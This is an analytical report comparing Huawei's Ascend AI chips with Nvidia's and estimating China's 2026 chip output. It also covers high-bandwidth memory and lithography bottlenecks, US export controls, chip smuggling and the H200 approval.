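Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the rated peak speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, so its chips will add roughly 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Chinese firms get more computing power by renting Nvidia chips abroad, and in the autumn of 2026 some also imported the H200, an older but powerful Nvidia chip.

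### How the chips compare

A chip's peak speed is the number of calculations it could do each second if it never had to wait for data. It is usually measured in petaflops (PFLOPS), each a million billion calculations a second. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so peak speed depends on the number format. Of the formats below, 16-bit numbers are the most precise and 4-bit numbers the least. Memory size limits how large an AI model a chip can hold, and memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can read from that memory.

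*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech at a Huawei conference, set out the company's plans for AI chips up to 2028. The table compares these chips with Nvidia's.

| Chip | Available | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 0.78 (16-bit) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 (4-bit) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
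| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Due late 2026 | 2 (4-bit) | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Due 2027 | 4 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s or more |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Due late 2028 | 8 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 (8-bit) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13.5 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | about 35 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

Most of the figures come from Xu, Epoch AI and Nvidia's specifications. The 970's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and the 910C's date from TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The 910C's speed is Huawei's figure for a system of 384 chips, divided by 384. Rubin's speed follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's lead will reach 17.5 times in 2027.

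How far Huawei trails depends on the job. When an AI model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole question, and the speed of this stage depends mostly on how fast the chip calculates. It then generates the answer piece by piece, which depends mostly on how fast it reads its memory. Nvidia's B300 calculates 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950, but it reads its memory only twice as fast as the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has cheaper and slower memory, for the first stage, and the 950DT for the second stage and for training.

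Price narrows the gap further. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300. At those prices the B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has not published a price, so this comparison is rough.

Huawei's Ascend 950 does 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei about four years behind, and expects it to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, is likely to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024.

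The gap is probably wider in practice than in the specifications, because Nvidia's software is more mature and leaves its chips idle less often. The 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's rated speed, but the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed 60 percent as well, according to McGuire.

Xu gave no power figures for any of the chips. To match a B300's calculations per watt, an Ascend 950 would have to use about a seventh of the power. Nvidia rates the B300 at up to 1,400 watts, so the Ascend would need to run on about 200 watts, which would be very little for a large AI chip.

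### The Council on Foreign Relations forecast

In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published an influential analysis of this gap by McGuire. McGuire concluded that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio would grow to seventeen by the second half of 2027.

McGuire took the best chip that each company sold or planned to sell at each date, using the roadmaps both had published that year, and compared them by total processing performance, which US export rules use to decide which chips need a licence. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it uses less precise numbers.

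| Chip | Calculation | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 780 × 16 | about 12,500 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 × 4 | 54,000 |

By these figures, the B300 is 4.3 times as powerful as the 910C, close to McGuire's figure of five times. They also match McGuire's most surprising finding, that Huawei's chip for 2026 would be less powerful than its chip for 2025. McGuire suggested this might be because SMIC was struggling to make powerful AI chips, or because TSMC had made most of the earlier ones.

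The chips of 2026 mostly confirmed this. Epoch AI lists the same specifications for the 950 that Huawei announced, so by McGuire's measure the chip is about a third less powerful than the 910C. A teardown of the 910C also found processor dies from TSMC, which is good evidence for McGuire's second explanation.

But the 950 is better than the 910C for some purposes. It can compute directly with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which the 910C can't. For models that work well with 4-bit numbers, the 950 is about 2.5 times as fast as the 910C is with 16-bit ones. McGuire acknowledged that total processing performance leaves out the benefit of using smaller numbers, but expected that counting it would favour Nvidia. It did when Huawei's best chip was the 910C, but it favours Nvidia less now that the 950 can use them.

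The forecast of seventeen for 2027 may be too high. In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It had planned to launch the 960 at the end of 2027. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, has reportedly been delayed to 2028. If Huawei keeps to the new dates and the 960DT has the 4 PFLOPS that Xu announced, Rubin will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best chip for most of 2027.

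### How many AI chips does China make?

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire collected several of them, and Epoch AI published a higher one in 2026.

| Source | Year | What it counts | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | All of China | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | Huawei | 200,000–300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | Huawei | 300,000–400,000 |
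| Epoch AI | 2025 | Huawei | 800,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2026 | Huawei | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | Huawei | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei | 1.5 million |

Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 5.9 million in 2026. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

Cambricon, another Chinese maker of AI chips, planned to deliver 500,000 of them in 2026, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It may deliver fewer, as even Huawei has struggled to meet demand. Peddie (2026) reported in September that Huawei had admitted its supply was falling short of orders.

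The estimates differ partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 Ascend 910C chips, which need two dies each. But it expected Huawei to finish less than half that number of chips because the company lacked enough high-bandwidth memory.

Estimates also differ because Huawei had large stocks of foreign parts. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for it in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect. An estimate of what Chinese factories can make will therefore be much lower than an estimate of what Huawei can assemble. Outsiders also have to guess how much memory smugglers bring in. Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggled memory on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls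 it highly speculative.

### Converting the chips into Nvidia equivalents

Because the chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. An Ascend 950 does 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and an H100 does 1.98, so one 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. A 910C does 0.78 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and an H100 does 0.99, so one 910C counts as 0.79. The following calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates of how many of each chip Huawei will make in 2026.

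| Chip | Number made in 2026 | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, an average of almost four each. Huawei's total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks the figure could be as high as 6 percent. Without the 910Cs in the table, which depend on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, it would be 2.4 percent.

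McGuire's forecasts for 2026 are close to this, with Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in the high case and under 3 percent in the median case. The high case for 2025 assumed 800,000 Huawei chips, which McGuire described as double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI later arrived at the same number. McGuire's overall conclusion still holds, because Huawei was far behind even in the high case.

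Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives a lower share, less than 1 percent. It counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all its US competitors, not just Nvidia's.

### Is the 2 percent figure right?

Tim Fist forecast in the New York Times that Chinese companies would make 2 percent as many AI chips as foreign companies in 2026. That looks far too low as a count of chips. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal 25 percent of Nvidia's output. Google also made about 3 million AI chips in 2025, by McGuire's estimate. If it made as many in 2026, Huawei's output would still equal 17 percent of Nvidia's and Google's combined.

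As a count of chips, the forecast would be right only if China made about 180,000 in 2026. That is close to the Commerce Department's estimate for 2025, so Fist may have based the forecast on a similarly low figure.

For computing power, 2 percent is much closer to the truth. McGuire estimates that Google's chips had about a third of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025. If that ratio held in 2026, the two companies would together make about 31 million H100-equivalents. Cambricon's 500,000 chips would add roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei's 880,000 if they were all as powerful as Cambricon's best chip of 2025. China's share would then be a little over 3 percent, and somewhat lower if the total included other foreign firms such as AMD.

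### Linking many weaker chips together

Large AI models run on many chips at once, so Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its first large system, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Huawei also rents it out through its cloud service as CloudMatrix 384. The system's peak speed is 300 PFLOPS, about the same as 300 Nvidia H100s. By total processing performance, it is about 20 percent more powerful than an Nvidia rack of 72 B300s, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

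The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in late 2026 and connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. It occupies 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres. In 17 racks, 1,214 Nvidia B300s could match its 4-bit speed of about 16,400 PFLOPS.

Xu said that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin system that Nvidia planned for late 2026. But it would use 114 times as many chips as Nvidia's system, which has 72. Huawei's comparison therefore implies that a Rubin chip is about 17 times as powerful as an Ascend 950.

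The extra chips use a lot of electricity. Chan says that Huawei's systems are less power-efficient than comparable American ones, but gives no figures. If each Ascend drew 500 watts, for example, the 8,192 chips in an Atlas 950 would need about 4.1 megawatts, compared with at most 1.7 megawatts for the 1,214 B300s. Huawei's system also needs more switches and optical links, which use power too. China can supply this power more easily than most countries, because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

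Communication between chips is a harder problem. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips, so it connects them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in the system. Data going to a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested, so the system works best when software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips.

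This design suits "mixture of experts" AI models, which consist of many smaller parts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Huawei can spread these parts over many chips, so that each chip has less to hold and compute. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems, but notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how well the new one works.

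Huawei can't build many of these systems either. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill only 39 of the largest SuperPoDs. Huawei said in September that it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes" to over 370 customers, but that number includes smaller systems, and the company didn't give a breakdown.

### Training models on Huawei chips

Chinese companies find it easier to run AI models on Ascend chips than to train them there. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek optimised a later model, V4, to run on Ascends, but that does not mean it trained V4 on them.

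Huawei's chips can train large models, at least when its own engineers do the work. In 2025 Huawei researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Other companies find training on Ascends harder because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks the software could improve quickly as more Chinese companies use it and report problems, but for now these companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

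### Renting and smuggling Nvidia chips

US export controls have allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power from data centres outside China. Brookings cites reports that data centres in Singapore and Malaysia buy American chips without needing a licence and lease them to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department said it would require a licence for chip exports to companies headquartered in China, even for their facilities abroad. Brookings takes this as an attempt to stop Chinese companies from using the chips abroad. But such a requirement mainly affects data centres that Chinese companies own, and these companies may still be able to rent from a Malaysian owner.

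Brookings argues that the rented capacity is too small to show that China depends on American chips, but it gives no total, so the claim is hard to check. Chan thinks the rented capacity matters more, and lists overseas computing power and smuggled chips among the likely reasons that Chinese AI developers have stayed close behind American ones.

Smugglers have also brought restricted chips into China. In 2024 the New York Times found vendors in Shenzhen who said they had sold hundreds or thousands of them, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

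### The approval of Nvidia's H200

Nvidia used to sell Chinese customers the H20, a weaker chip that it designed to comply with US rules. Those sales earned it between $12 billion and $15 billion in 2024. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. But the Chinese government cited security concerns and told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it.

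On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would also allow sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 it began reviewing export applications case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

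McGuire had warned that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. But according to Brookings, Nvidia had sold none to Chinese companies by mid-May because the Chinese government would not let them buy any. Trump said the Chinese "want to try and develop their own".

According to Brookings, Beijing refused partly because Chinese officials wanted domestic chipmakers to have customers, even if AI companies had to work with weaker chips for some years. Officials had also seen Washington approve, block and re-approve the H20, and did not want to rely on a supplier that could be cut off at any time. McGuire had said that refusing the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. That now looks unlikely to be the main reason, because Beijing also held back the better chip once Washington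 offered it.

Beijing later let some H200s in. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If all ten approved companies had bought 10,000 each, the average price would have been $24,000 per chip, which is plausible given that a B300 costs roughly $40,000.

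A much larger number, about 600,000 H200s, were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips together have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

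On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and that its sales forecast included none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The United States had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), and they may have played a part. But Nvidia also had little reason to send more chips while Beijing was still holding up the ones in Hong Kong.

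## Is lithography what holds Chinese output down?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), not lithography, was probably the main limit on how many AI chips China made in 2026. The lack of EUV machines affects how good each chip is more than how many China can make, though it would also limit the number if China had plenty of memory.

A bottleneck here means the input whose increase would raise output most. An AI chip needs its parts in fixed proportions. An Ascend 910C, for example, takes two processor dies and eight 16 GB stacks of memory. If Huawei has enough dies for a million chips but enough memory for only 300,000, more dies would not let it make more chips.

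### The case for lithography

Without EUV, SMIC relies on multiple patterning, which leaves it with fewer working chips from each wafer. Each chip is also weaker, because SMIC can't fit as many transistors into the same area. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's "primary bottleneck in the near term" was its capacity to make advanced chips, and blamed the lack of EUV machines for low yields and high costs.

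Chinese chip designers seem to be short of wafers. Liang and Li call SMIC's 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, 2026). SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices (James, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026). But most of SMIC's capacity is for older kinds of chips, so its overall utilization rate is weak evidence of a shortage at 7 nm.

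Chan understates China's production of advanced wafers by putting it at 20,000 a year. The figure comes from Nikkei and is almost certainly monthly. At SMIC's likely yields, 20,000 wafers would hold six or seven million working phone chips, but Huawei ships tens of millions of phones a year.

A shortage of advanced wafers also doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of lithography machines. Meeting Huawei's 2026 target for Ascend dies would occupy only four or five immersion machines, and China buys dozens a year. The better argument that lithography limits output is therefore about yield.

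At TSMC's defect rate, about 63 percent of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 20 to 39 percent at SMIC. If SMIC matched that rate, it would get 1.6 to 3 times as many good dies from each wafer. EUV would probably give it only part of that gain, because TSMC reached very high yields on its first 7 nm process with the same kind of machine that SMIC uses. SMIC would also need some years to learn to use EUV.

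### What high-bandwidth memory does

Memory makers build HBM by stacking DRAM chips and connecting them vertically. Thousands of fine wires link each stack to the processor beside it, so data moves much faster than it could across a circuit board.

AI models need this speed because the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece of text it generates. If it has to read 100 GB each time, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s, such as the Ascend 950DT, can do this at most 40 times a second, and the 950PR, with 1.6 TB/s, at most 16 times. A faster processor would not raise either limit, but a chip can serve several users with each reading.

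Three companies make nearly all HBM. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 percent and 33 percent of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

### The controls of December 2024 and China's stockpile

The US controls on HBM gave exporters four weeks to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, more than half of the 13 million China obtained in total. Chinese firms had also expected the controls. In the ChinaTalk interview *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis complains that Washington had signalled its plans for nine months.

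Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. But Samsung's last-minute shipments were largely HBM2E, according to Epoch AI, so the buyers evidently expected the controls to cover it too.

Thirteen million HBM stacks are enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that HBM had become the bottleneck because this stockpile was running out. They forecast that Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with the memory available, and could make over 5 million if it had enough memory.

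The higher number depends on a generous estimate of SMIC's capacity. Five million 910Cs need 10 million good dies, which would take about 26,000 wafers a month at a 40 percent yield, or 52,000 at 20 percent. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. But if Nikkei is right that China was making under 20,000, SMIC could have supplied dies for at most 1.9 million chips at a 20 percent yield, even if it made no phone chips. Memory would still have been the tighter limit, but by a factor of about six instead of seventeen.

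The lower number was wrong, at least as a count of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Half of these are 950PRs, which probably use something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. Patel and colleagues had considered this option but thought such memory too slow for the best AI models. Huawei avoided this problem by designing the 950PR to process questions rather than generate answers. Another 430,000 chips use foreign HBM from the stockpile or smugglers, and 80,000 more use newly smuggled HBM. The remaining chips, about 240,000, use Chinese-made HBM, which is close to what Patel and colleagues expected from domestic supply.

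The memory shortage reduced the quality of Huawei's chips as well as their number. Half of its 2026 chips have slower memory than the 910C had the year before, and Huawei would have had little reason to use slower memory without the shortage.

### Signs of a memory shortage

Some of the best evidence is a report in The Information, an American technology news site, that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM (cited in Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Huawei would be unlikely to do this unless it had processors without memory to go with them.

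Prices also rose. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon and two smaller firms raised their prices by similar amounts. Huawei's new price is nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT. Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as a 950DT bought for $20,000, and about six times as many as one bought for $37,255.

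Smugglers have brought HBM into China attached to non-working decoy processors, so that it looks like part of a finished chip. Stan quotes a Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000, presumably for one stack. In its estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI assumes $15 per GB, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. Epoch AI calculates the amount of smuggled memory from the revenue of the smugglers' suppliers, so its estimate is too high if those suppliers also charge much more than $360 a stack.

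The Chinese government's requests fit the same explanation. In trade talks in 2025, it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. This is weaker evidence than the prices, since Beijing may have asked only for what it thought it could get, and EUV machines would also have required Dutch consent.

### How far has CXMT got?

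ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and its best hope of replacing foreign HBM. It earned 10 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it has had much more trouble with HBM.

CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, a generation newer than HBM2E, by October 2025, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported a plan to start mass production in 2026. But Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites industry insiders who said that HBM3 was still in testing and would probably not reach mass production that year.

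CXMT then moved on to HBM3E, the generation that brought in most of the world's HBM revenue in 2026. In late October Reuters reported that the company would begin limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E, and CXMT plans to expand production in 2027, according to The Investor, a South Korean news site.

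These reports cast doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would make 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. Epoch AI itself allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so wafers that CXMT started in November would not be in finished chips until about April 2027. In late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping chips with HBM under its own brand but had not named the manufacturer. Huawei may have a Chinese supplier that outsiders don't know about, or may be relying on more foreign memory than Epoch AI thinks.

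SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI.

### Is the memory shortage really a lithography shortage?

Lithography probably explains some of CXMT's difficulties, but not most of them. CXMT can't buy EUV machines, so it has to use multiple patterning for its finest layers, and a trade-press article reposted by SemiWiki (2026) gives this as a reason to worry about its yield. But HBM3E can be made without EUV, as Micron has done.

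Stacking is a large part of the difficulty. One bad layer or connection can ruin the whole stack, so small losses multiply. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has a 96 percent chance of surviving, about 72 percent of stacks work (0.96⁸), which is close to the yield reported for SK Hynix. At 84 percent per layer, about 25 percent work, which is close to the yield reported for CXMT, though CXMT may also lose chips before it stacks them. CXMT could therefore greatly increase its output by improving its stacking, without better lithography.

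### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in breach of US export controls. Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. The dies were enough for about 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers to make as many good dies at a 20 percent yield. By Nikkei's figure, that is nine months of China's entire advanced output. The TSMC dies therefore postponed the effects of SMIC's low yields. Huawei made about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, and it could have built them all with TSMC's dies.

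Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026. Huawei now depends on SMIC for new dies, so SMIC's yield matters more than it did when SemiAnalysis first called memory the bottleneck. Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still order their processors from TSMC, which reduces the demand on SMIC. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei gets networking chips and server processors from TSMC through other shell companies.

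### Etching, deposition and inspection tools

Multiple patterning makes a fab depend more on etching, deposition and inspection tools. The main foreign suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Fabs need these tools to run, but that does not make them the bottleneck, because Chinese firms have been able to buy large numbers of them.

Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues note that Japan often adopts US controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese fabs time to stock up. Many important Japanese suppliers get well over 40 percent of their revenue from China.

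The tools for making HBM are also mostly available. CXMT can't buy the newest machines for bonding the layers, but it can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. It gets the equipment for making the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI divides chip stacking into eight steps and finds that export controls fully cover the tools for only one, filling the vertical connections with metal.

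Chinese suppliers are replacing some foreign tools. AMEC and Naura make etching and deposition equipment, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion. Naura is also one of three Chinese companies developing machines to assemble HBM, according to Tom's Hardware.

More tools would help, especially inspection tools that raised SMIC's yield. But in 2026 they would mostly have given Huawei more processors without memory.

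### Design software and engineers

Chip designers lay out and check their circuits with specialised software, most of it from American companies. Huawei designed the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950 under US restrictions, so a lack of software has not stopped it at 7 nm. That lack could matter more for LogicFolding, Huawei's stacking technique. Epoch AI lists design software among the things that must still improve before Huawei can reach its 2031 density target.

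The role of skilled engineers is harder to assess. Chinese firms have hired some of the best, with SMIC recruiting from TSMC, and CXMT from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron also taught CXMT parts of the manufacturing process, according to Patel and colleagues. Experience probably explains much of the difference in yield between CXMT and SK Hynix. Engineers gain that experience partly by making chips in large volumes, so hiring more of them would not quickly give CXMT what SK Hynix has learned over years of production.

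### Huawei's software

Developers program Nvidia's chips with software called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature, but that did not limit how many chips Huawei sold in 2026. Its Ascend 910C had sold out in China by August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

Better software could still add a lot of usable computing power without more chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system generated nearly five times as much text per second with one program for running AI models as with another. The test shows that software can matter as much as several years of better hardware, though it doesn't measure the gap between CANN and CUDA. Huawei changed the Ascend 950's design to support CUDA's style of programming, which should make it easier to move software from Nvidia's chips.

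### Which runs out first?

To see when yield matters, suppose that SMIC gives Huawei 5,000 wafers a month for Ascend 910Cs, a quarter of Nikkei's figure for China's advanced output. Each wafer holds about 80 dies, so at a 20 percent yield Huawei gets 960,000 good dies a year, enough for 480,000 chips at two dies each.

If Huawei has only the 2 million memory stacks that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026, it has enough for 250,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs from its stockpile and smuggled memory, which would take about 3.4 million foreign stacks. With those added, Huawei would have 5.4 million stacks, enough for 675,000 chips.

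| Memory stacks | Yield | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Chips made | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20% | 480,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | Memory |
| 2 million | 40% | 960,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | Memory |
| 5.4 million | 20% | 480,000 | 675,000 | 480,000 | Dies |
| 5.4 million | 40% | 960,000 | 675,000 | 675,000 | Memory |

With only Chinese memory, doubling the yield adds no chips because memory is the limit. With the foreign stacks, dies run out first at the lower yield, and doubling the yield adds 195,000 chips before memory becomes the limit again. The calculation leaves out packaging failures, which waste both dies and memory and so don't affect which runs out first.

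With 2 million memory stacks, Huawei would run out of dies before stacks only if SMIC gave it fewer than about 2,600 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield, or 1,300 at 40 percent.

Huawei's actual mix of chips is less one-sided, because the 950PR needs dies but no HBM. At SMIC's estimated yields, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take roughly 6,000 to 10,000 wafers a month, including an allowance for packaging failures. If Huawei also makes 30 million phone processors a year, they would take another 7,000 to 8,000. Together they would use between two-thirds and nine-tenths of SMIC's output if it processes 20,000 wafers a month, leaving little for Cambricon and the other chip designers waiting for capacity. If SMIC can process 45,000 or more, as Patel and colleagues estimate, it has plenty to spare.

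This largely explains why Chan and SemiAnalysis disagree. If the low estimates of SMIC's capacity are right, wafers are nearly as scarce as memory, and more wafers would let Huawei make more 950PRs. If the high estimates are right, memory is clearly the bottleneck. In both cases, only more HBM would let Huawei make more of the chips it designed for training models and generating answers.

### More chips or better chips

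Epoch AI distinguishes what limits the number of chips Huawei can make from what limits their quality. It compares Nvidia's output with the number of chips, excluding the 950PR, that Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

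The last row is the product of the two above it. In 2026 Nvidia's lead comes mostly from having more memory. By 2028 it comes almost equally from memory and from better chips, because CXMT will be making more HBM while Nvidia moves to much faster processors.

More memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

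Lithography accounts for part of the difference in quality. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950. Its two dies have about twice the area of Huawei's, and TSMC's 5 nm-class process fits about 1.2 times as many transistors into each square millimetre as SMIC's N+3. Together these give the B300 about 2.6 times as many transistors. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from everything else, including the chip's design, clock speed and power supply. Part of this remaining factor also depends on the manufacturing process, since better transistors can run faster on the same power.

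Transistor density will matter more with Nvidia's Rubin, because TSMC's 3 nm process fits twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's N+3. Huawei could respond by putting more silicon in each chip to get more computing power from each GB of scarce memory. But it would then need more wafers from SMIC to make the same number of chips, and yield could become the bottleneck.

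## Can China obtain or build an EUV machine?

There is no public evidence that China has obtained one of ASML's EUV machines. It is trying to build its own, and a government project in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype made EUV light but had not produced a working chip by that December, when Reuters revealed its existence. Most forecasters think China will not make chips in volume with its own EUV machines until at least the second half of the 2030s, although it could print some chips with one by about 2030.

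### The suspicion that a machine had reached China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration suspected an EUV machine was operating in China. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised the suspicion with ASML's senior executives in several meetings, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

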